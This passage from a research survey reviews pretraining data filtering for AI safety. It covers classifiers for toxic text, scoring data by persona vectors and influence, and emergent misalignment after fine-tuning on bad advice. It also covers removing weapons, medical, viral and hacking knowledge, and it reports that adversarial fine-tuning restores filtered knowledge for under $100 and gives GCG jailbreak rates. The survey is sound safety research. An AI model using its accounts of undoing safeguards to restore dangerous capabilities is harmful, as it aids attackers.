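HarmFormer did best on sexual content, which is usually visible in the words themselves. It was weakest at the distinction the team most wanted to capture, between promoting harm and reporting it. It missed more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence, and most of its false positives were pages that only reported a harmful act or statement. GPT-4o made the same mistake, so HarmFormer probably learned it from the training labels.

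HarmFormer's real recall is probably lower than the table suggests. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that experts considered toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic. If the two models' misses were unrelated, HarmFormer would find about 64% of the pages that experts would consider toxic.

In the wider survey, GPT-4o labelled 3.9% of FineWeb pages toxic and 10.6% topical, so a filter that could not tell the two apart would delete nearly three pages of discussion for every toxic one. The survey also puts an upper limit on the prompt's false-positive rate. The prompt flagged 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic, so even if every flag were wrong, it would have flagged only about 2% of the harmless pages. This limit is below the 5% in the example above, but not low enough to show that most flags are right.

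The prompt also did not transfer well to other models. Its F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and to 0.06 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which found only 3% of the toxic pages. Developers who switch judge models therefore have to retest the rubric, even if the new model is generally more capable.

HarmFormer covers only English and has no labels specifically for deception, manipulation or power-seeking. Its focus on intent also makes it unsuitable for removing dangerous skills, because an ethical hacking lesson may teach the same techniques as a criminal one. Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text, so the scores don't show whether the filter would improve a model's behaviour.

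### Labelling by effect

A developer ultimately wants to know how a document would affect a model, and the document's content may be a poor guide. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) argues that neither human annotators nor leading models can reliably spot data that will cause unintended behaviour. Some researchers therefore try to measure the effect directly.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed one method in 2025 based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". To find the "evil" direction, a researcher prompts a model to answer questions as an evil character and then as a harmless one. A second model discards answers that don't fit the role. The researcher averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts the harmless average from the evil one. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations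 while it writes, a form of steering, makes its answers more evil.

The same vector can score training examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

Score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here *v* is the persona vector and *a* is the model's activations on an answer. Suppose the question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. If the training answer is "keep the cash" and the model would have answered "return it", the score is high. If the model would already have answered "keep the cash", the score is close to zero, because the example would teach it little.

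To test such scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. The models' scores for the unwanted trait fell substantially in every case.

The method was developed on post-trained models, but it could in principle work during pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they replaced the instruction to be evil with a description of a malicious man named Alex and let the model continue the story. The early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, although they pointed in a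 noticeably different direction from the later ones. A developer could therefore train a model briefly and use it to score the rest of the corpus, but the study did not test this.

In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a related method for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The paper, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes a test on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. It finds the features that are more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and predicts that training will strengthen them.

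*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with the results of training a model on the data. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9). For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, partly because some of the relevant groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

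Some of the problems Goodfire found would be easy to miss by reading the data. On sensitive topics, the preferred answers often contained links to sources. The trained model learned to add links too, but nearly all were invented. A rubric for harmful content would probably pass an answer because it included sources. Other preferred answers complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and training on them made the model less likely to refuse such requests. Goodfire reports that its interventions restored the refusals but only partly reduced the invented links. In Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, removing flagged pairs and retraining also reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests.

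### Content and effect compared

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. After OLMo 3 7B was trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on 44 test questions, most of which were unrelated to careers.

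They ranked the examples in two ways. WildGuard, a safety classifier, scored how harmful each one was. An influence score estimated how much each example had pushed the model towards misaligned answers. They calculated this score by comparing the parameter change each example would cause with the change that would make such answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again.

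| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All of these examples were bad advice, so the test was hard for a classifier designed to separate harmful text from harmless text. When half of the examples were good advice, WildGuard identified the bad ones with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence score. But filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, so an almost perfect content label is not necessarily the best guide to what to remove.

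Labelling text by its effect on a model avoids some of the difficulties above. The writer's intent no longer matters, because a sincere falsehood and a lie in the same words would have the same effect. It might also help with depiction. If a novel has already established a villain, the model would probably continue the scene with villainous dialogue, so the difference between its version and the author's could be small. But the wallet example depends on a clear division between question and answer, which most web pages lack. A developer would have to split each page at some point and have the model continue it. Nobody in these studies tried this on ordinary web text.

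A model that misunderstands irony, slang or a less common language will produce misleading activations. A long document still needs more than one score. Someone has to describe the trait in words before the method can find its direction, so filtering with an "ambition" vector could penalise an election memoir as well as a coup manual. The base-rate problem also applies whenever a developer turns a score into a yes-or-no decision.

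The effect of a training example also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from models of different families and sizes broadly agreed on which examples were harmful but not on which were most influential. The scores worked best for the model that produced them. A developer could reuse a content label for years but might have to recompute influence scores for each new model.

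The computation also takes longer. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples with the persona-vector formula and 1,161 seconds with standard influence functions. At those speeds, a billion documents would take about 39,000 hours with the first method and 320,000 with the second, compared with 3,750 for the small classifier in the cost table. Web documents may also be longer than the test examples, which would increase the scoring time. A faster version took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples by leaving out the model's own answer, but this also removes the comparison that might protect the novel.

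People can check a content label by reading the document, but the only full test of an effect label is to train the model with and without the text. Paulo and colleagues did this 12 times for each filter they tested, which was practical with 5,900 examples. At the scale of pretraining, developers would have to run the test on much smaller models, and the documents that most influence a small model may not be the ones that most influence a large one.

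## Does removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus keep it out of the model?

Filtering can keep much of a narrow body of knowledge out of a model, usually with little damage to the rest of the model. But the model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. Anyone who can download the model and obtain suitable data can also train the knowledge back in. In the two cases where researchers have calculated the computing cost of this training, it was less than $100.

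Removing dangerous knowledge is the clearest test of filtering because the target is a topic rather than a trait such as deception. A reader can recognise the topic from the page alone, and researchers can check whether the filtering worked by asking the model questions with known answers.

A filter that works on weapons knowledge might do nothing for honesty, because a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method but not to lie or flatter. The experiments are also limited because they use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and most ask multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether a model could guide someone through the practical work.

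### Anthropic's weapons-data experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an attempt to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first compared several classifiers. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It produced harmless examples by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version trained only to be helpful produced harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

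Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, reached an F1 of 0.96 on these documents. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used the small one.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Both members of a pair had the same number of training examples, because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% relative fall, which measures the loss against the model's lead over guessing:

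(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model knew little about weapons to begin with, and filtering removed only a third of that knowledge. The team also tried several thresholds and reported these figures for the one it selected, so they may somewhat overstate how well filtering works.

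A classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. The large classifier had a higher F1 than the small one, but when the team added it as a second stage after the small one, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents used for testing. Staff also read samples of what the small classifier had flagged and found that they matched the target, which supports its precision but doesn't show how much the filter missed.

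The experiment left open whether someone could restore the lost knowledge with further training.

### Deep Ignorance

That question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block some of them. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and users can undo the model's safeguards by training it further, which researchers call adversarial fine-tuning.

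In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering would survive such an attack. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They targeted the biology part of WMDP, which covers subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of key terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. Any document in the corpus with at least two of the terms went to the second stage, a ModernBERT classifier they had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the language model.

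They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they deleted every pretraining document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier to check whether any should be kept. The two filtering strategies differed only in midtraining.

| Strategy | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
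|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: classifier checks flagged midtraining documents | 8.42% | 4.96% |

With the weak strategy, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same and probably helped preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

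The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the standard test. That figure overstates its knowledge, because a program that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two harder versions. In one, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the other, they presented the options one at a time and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

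On the version of the test that showed no answer options, filtering reduced scores to the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but still beat guessing. The team found no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

For the attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocklist, making two passes that totaled about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, while earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

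A likely reason is that post-training leaves the knowledge latent, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but every defence failed when the team combined this open-book test with fine-tuning.

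O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper could also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. This is less reassuring when the model is a capable AI agent that could find many papers and work out how to combine them.

The team also added false information about the same subjects to the midtraining data, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge. This often raised the models' scores on the questions testing dangerous knowledge. The team suspects that even false biology made the models better at exploiting hints in the test.

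Filtering to prevent harmful behaviour has given weaker results. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked existing models whose makers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. This explanation fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis.

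### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even when only part of it is dangerous. If it keeps the page, even a few dangerous words can matter, because models learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

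To label tokens, the researchers started with a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described what each of the autoencoder's features responded to, and another picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their averages. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

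This is too slow for a whole corpus, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on the labels. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left. Context on both sides helps with a word like "virus", which may refer to an infection or a computer program. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

They tried two ways of removing the flagged tokens. Masking leaves them in the text but excludes them from the loss:

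Loss = −(1/n) × Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, *mᵢ* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, and *n* is the number of unflagged tokens. The model can still use a flagged token as context for later ones, so it may learn something about that token. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

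In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. It could remove as much medical text while deleting less of the other text.

#### Why the effect grows with scale

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how far filtering set each one back:

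Slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones did. The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it seems to be extrapolated. The models span only two to three orders of magnitude in computing, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest one's computing would be smaller than any in the study.

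Other tests support the general result. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but their performance in biology fell only slightly. Their written answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Filtering might eventually become less effective as models scale up. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from material that a search tool supplies.

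The researchers also tested whether a model could learn to refuse questions about a subject it had barely read about. After refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering refused medical and ordinary requests at similar rates. The researchers think the token-filtered models had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

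#### How much label errors matter

To find out how accurate the labels had to be, Rathi and Radford flipped some of them at random. If a classifier is right about a share *a* of tokens and the researcher flips a share *r* of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier was right about 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of the labels would raise the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

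A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold at which it flags text. This removes nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but models of every size tested lost some general ability.

Token classifiers can also learn from rough labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token in a sentence or document the same label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, a large token classifier trained on a small one's output became more accurate than the small one, but document classifiers did not improve in this way.

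Random flips are a mild test in one respect, because they spread the errors over the whole subject. A real classifier may miss almost all the text on one topic, such as a technique with an unfamiliar name, and a model could then learn that topic in full.

### Protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested the durability of filtering on a different kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). Protein language models train on chains of amino acids, written as letters, and learn to predict hidden letters. Biologists use them to design and study proteins, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus.

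The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. As with medicine, the gap grew with model size.

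In a more practical test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the rankings were compared with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest under a slightly narrower filter, which removed viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
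| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Losses for individual virus families differed widely from the average. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models handled this family best, so filtering had more knowledge to remove. The loss was close to zero for the family that includes influenza.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they predicted those proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. Computation is measured in exaFLOPs (each a billion billion arithmetic operations), and prices are based on a rate of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

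| Parameters | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the original training of the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs. Undoing the filter took less than half a percent of that. It made the model's predictions slightly worse for non-viral proteins, but this decline was much smaller than the improvement for viral ones.

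Research on DNA models gives similar results. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. In a joint project with several universities and research groups, the AI company Scale found that harmful knowledge may persist in a DNA model's hidden layers despite filtering.

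### Why the durability results seem to conflict

O'Brien and colleagues call their filter highly resistant to fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that theirs is not durable, but the attacks were similar in size. The computing figure for *Deep Ignorance* and the token count for the protein model below are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Largest protein model |
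|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Fine-tuning data | 305 million tokens | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens |
| Computing | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14–24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost | about $50 | $47–$79 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups compare filtering with different things. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with post-training safeguards, which are far easier to undo, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with an attacker's budget. Maiwald and colleagues calculated the $50 figure for *Deep Ignorance* themselves. They treat 305 million tokens as roughly the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount their models withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

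The availability of data is a bigger difference. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by virus, so the protein team could retrain its models on the kind of data it had removed. The $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance* requires a suitable collection of specialist text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble because choosing them would take expertise. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

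The tests also differ. The protein models had to get better at predicting sequences like those in their fine-tuning data, which is what fine-tuning trains most directly, while the language models had to answer questions about facts spread across thousands of papers. A language model could get much better at predicting the text of those papers before it answered many more questions correctly.

Results for document filtering also vary between language models. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading method for making a trained model forget a subject. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than tenfold between document filtering and post-training safeguards, but they used different models, attacks and safeguards.

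It is also unclear whether filters become harder to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. The studies used different baselines. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens, but Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more tokens, so a given amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the original training. In absolute terms, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning. If that trend continues, undoing a filter on a very large model could become expensive, but no one has tested this on models close to the size of today's best.

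For developers of open models, these results make controlling access to the data almost as important as filtering it. Somewhat encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing only some viral families mostly hurt performance on those families, so a model doesn't readily generalize from the other families to the missing ones. An attacker would therefore need data on the particular viruses of interest. Restricting access to new data on them could help, but would do little about sequences that are already public.

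### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a rare test of data removal on a leading model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that its models were getting better at hacking as it scaled up post-training. It traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, it removed both but kept general coding tasks.

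Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

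| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model is still very capable at hacking, but Moonshot's stated aim was more modest than making it harmless. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Without the removal, the model would have outscored DeepSeek's on this test.

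Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. This was therefore not a test of filtering a corpus from the start.

Filtering from the start might not have helped much more, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can understand unfamiliar code and find its mistakes already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability. The test also resembles the open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The source code and the hint supply many of the facts, so a model can succeed by reasoning from them, even if its training data included little about attacks.

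## What happens when text from hostile forums is included?

Adding 4chan posts to a small model's pretraining data makes the base model more toxic, but it also makes the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. In the main experiment on this question, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic after steering, prompting or fine-tuning than models trained on none. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Results have been worse when developers further trained a finished model on forum or social-media posts alone.

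### What removing toxic text costs

Researchers first studied what happens when toxic text is removed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For some of these models, they scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen score before training. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

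| Documents deleted from C4 | Text left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The models in the last row, trained on data with the mildest documents removed instead of the most toxic ones, were the best at recognising it.

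Some of the loss in question answering may come from having less text, but probably not all of it. A quality filter that left 73% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%. Toxic text also tends to be better written than one might expect. Documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average in both corpora that Longpre and colleagues examined. The books in the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, were more profane and sexually explicit than its other text, but a quality classifier rated them highly.

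The 2023 results provide little evidence about forums. When the team removed the Pile's books, toxic output fell noticeably and question answering got 2.7% worse. When they removed its social text, which made up only 1.2% of the data, neither measure changed much. The Pile's makers had also left out some sources because they were too toxic or explicit, so its social text was probably much milder than 4chan.

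Researchers have also tested whether later training can remove toxicity that a model has already learned. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes models that were pretrained further on selected text. They produced less toxic text without a prompt, but toxic prompts could still make them produce it. This supports the case for making toxicity easy to suppress instead of trying to erase it.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

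Li and colleagues suggest why a model that has seen little toxic text could be hard to detoxify. Steering pushes a model's activations along the direction that represents a concept. But a model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Because of this overlap, called superposition, pushing a model away from one concept also disturbs others.

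They measure the overlap with a quantity called entanglement. If *vᵢ* is the direction of concept *i*, written as a vector of length 1, the concept's entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept *j*

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line. The sign doesn't matter, because steering disturbs an opposite concept as much as an identical one.

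Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion. Moving the activations ten units away from toxicity then also moves them eight units away from religion, and the model may write badly about religion or avoid it. With an overlap of 0.2, the activations would move only two units away from religion.

Some overlap is unavoidable. If there are *N* directions in *M* dimensions and *N* is larger than *M*, the Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for the most entangled concept:

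max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This bound applies to the most entangled concept, and others can fall below it. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and spacing them evenly at 60 degrees gives all three exactly that value. If two of them crowd together instead, the third can be almost at right angles to both, with an entanglement near zero. Li and colleagues suspect that toxicity is one of the crowded concepts in a model trained on filtered text, because its direction overlaps with those of unrelated but more common concepts.

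They tested the idea on a toy model with four layers and only four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple random processes, each of which produced four distinct sequences of symbols, so the model had 12 features to represent. The bound for this case is

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = √0.18 = 0.43

The team then varied how much data one of the three processes contributed, training ten models on each mixture. Features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of around 0.8, so the models were far from the most even arrangement. When the varied process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others, but they approached the same level as its share of the data grew. This toy case supports adding text about a neglected concept, but it gives no reason to expect further gains once that concept is as common as the rest.

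### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Every model got the same amount of C4 text, so raising the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each level, with different random seeds. They went up to 25% to be sure the range would include the best amount, though they don't recommend using that much.

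Next, they checked whether the posts had given the models a clearer representation of toxicity. They trained probes on the attention heads of two models, one trained with no 4chan text and one with 25%. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens, and Olmo-1B has 384 of them. The probes were trained to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the 4chan model, but that model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which are the heads that matter for steering.

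The steering method, called inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The team tested it at three strengths, and tested a simple prompt asking for respectful output. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The RealToxicityPrompts prompts are unfinished passages chosen to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much each treatment damaged the model's language ability.

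| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
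| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model when neither was treated, but less toxic when both were given the same treatment, whichever treatment was used. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's level.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is not quite fair, because steering raised the 4chan model's loss more. Strong steering nearly doubled its perplexity, from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison holds the loss equal, which requires estimating the clean model's results between the strengths that the team tried. Drawing straight lines between those points gives:

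| Loss | ToxiGen: clean (estimated) | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean (estimated) | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model keeps a large advantage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is modest with weak steering and almost gone with medium steering. The probes had learned to recognise toxicity from ToxiGen statements, which may be why steering worked better on that benchmark.

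#### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few companies steer their models' activations in daily use, so results with ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues tried both supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

| 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
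|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Including 4chan text in the pretraining data made a difference of about two points with fine-tuning. With DPO, including 10% 4chan text reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by more than half, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. This is arguably the strongest result in the paper, because DPO is a standard method, the benefit appears on both tests, and damage to the model's language could explain hardly any of it.

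One possible explanation is that preference training works by contrast. If a model already assigns a high probability to insults, the training can lower that probability, whereas a model trained on filtered data might rarely produce insults for the training to penalize. The team did not test this explanation.

#### Jailbreaks

The models were also attacked with GCG, which uses a model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

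The second difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to give a harmful answer for that reason alone. The experiment gives little support to the idea that hostile text protects against jailbreaks.

#### General knowledge

The 4chan text did no clear harm to the models' general abilities. Li and colleagues compared models at the same total number of training tokens, so those with more 4chan text had seen less of C4. Scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, rose slightly and then fell back:

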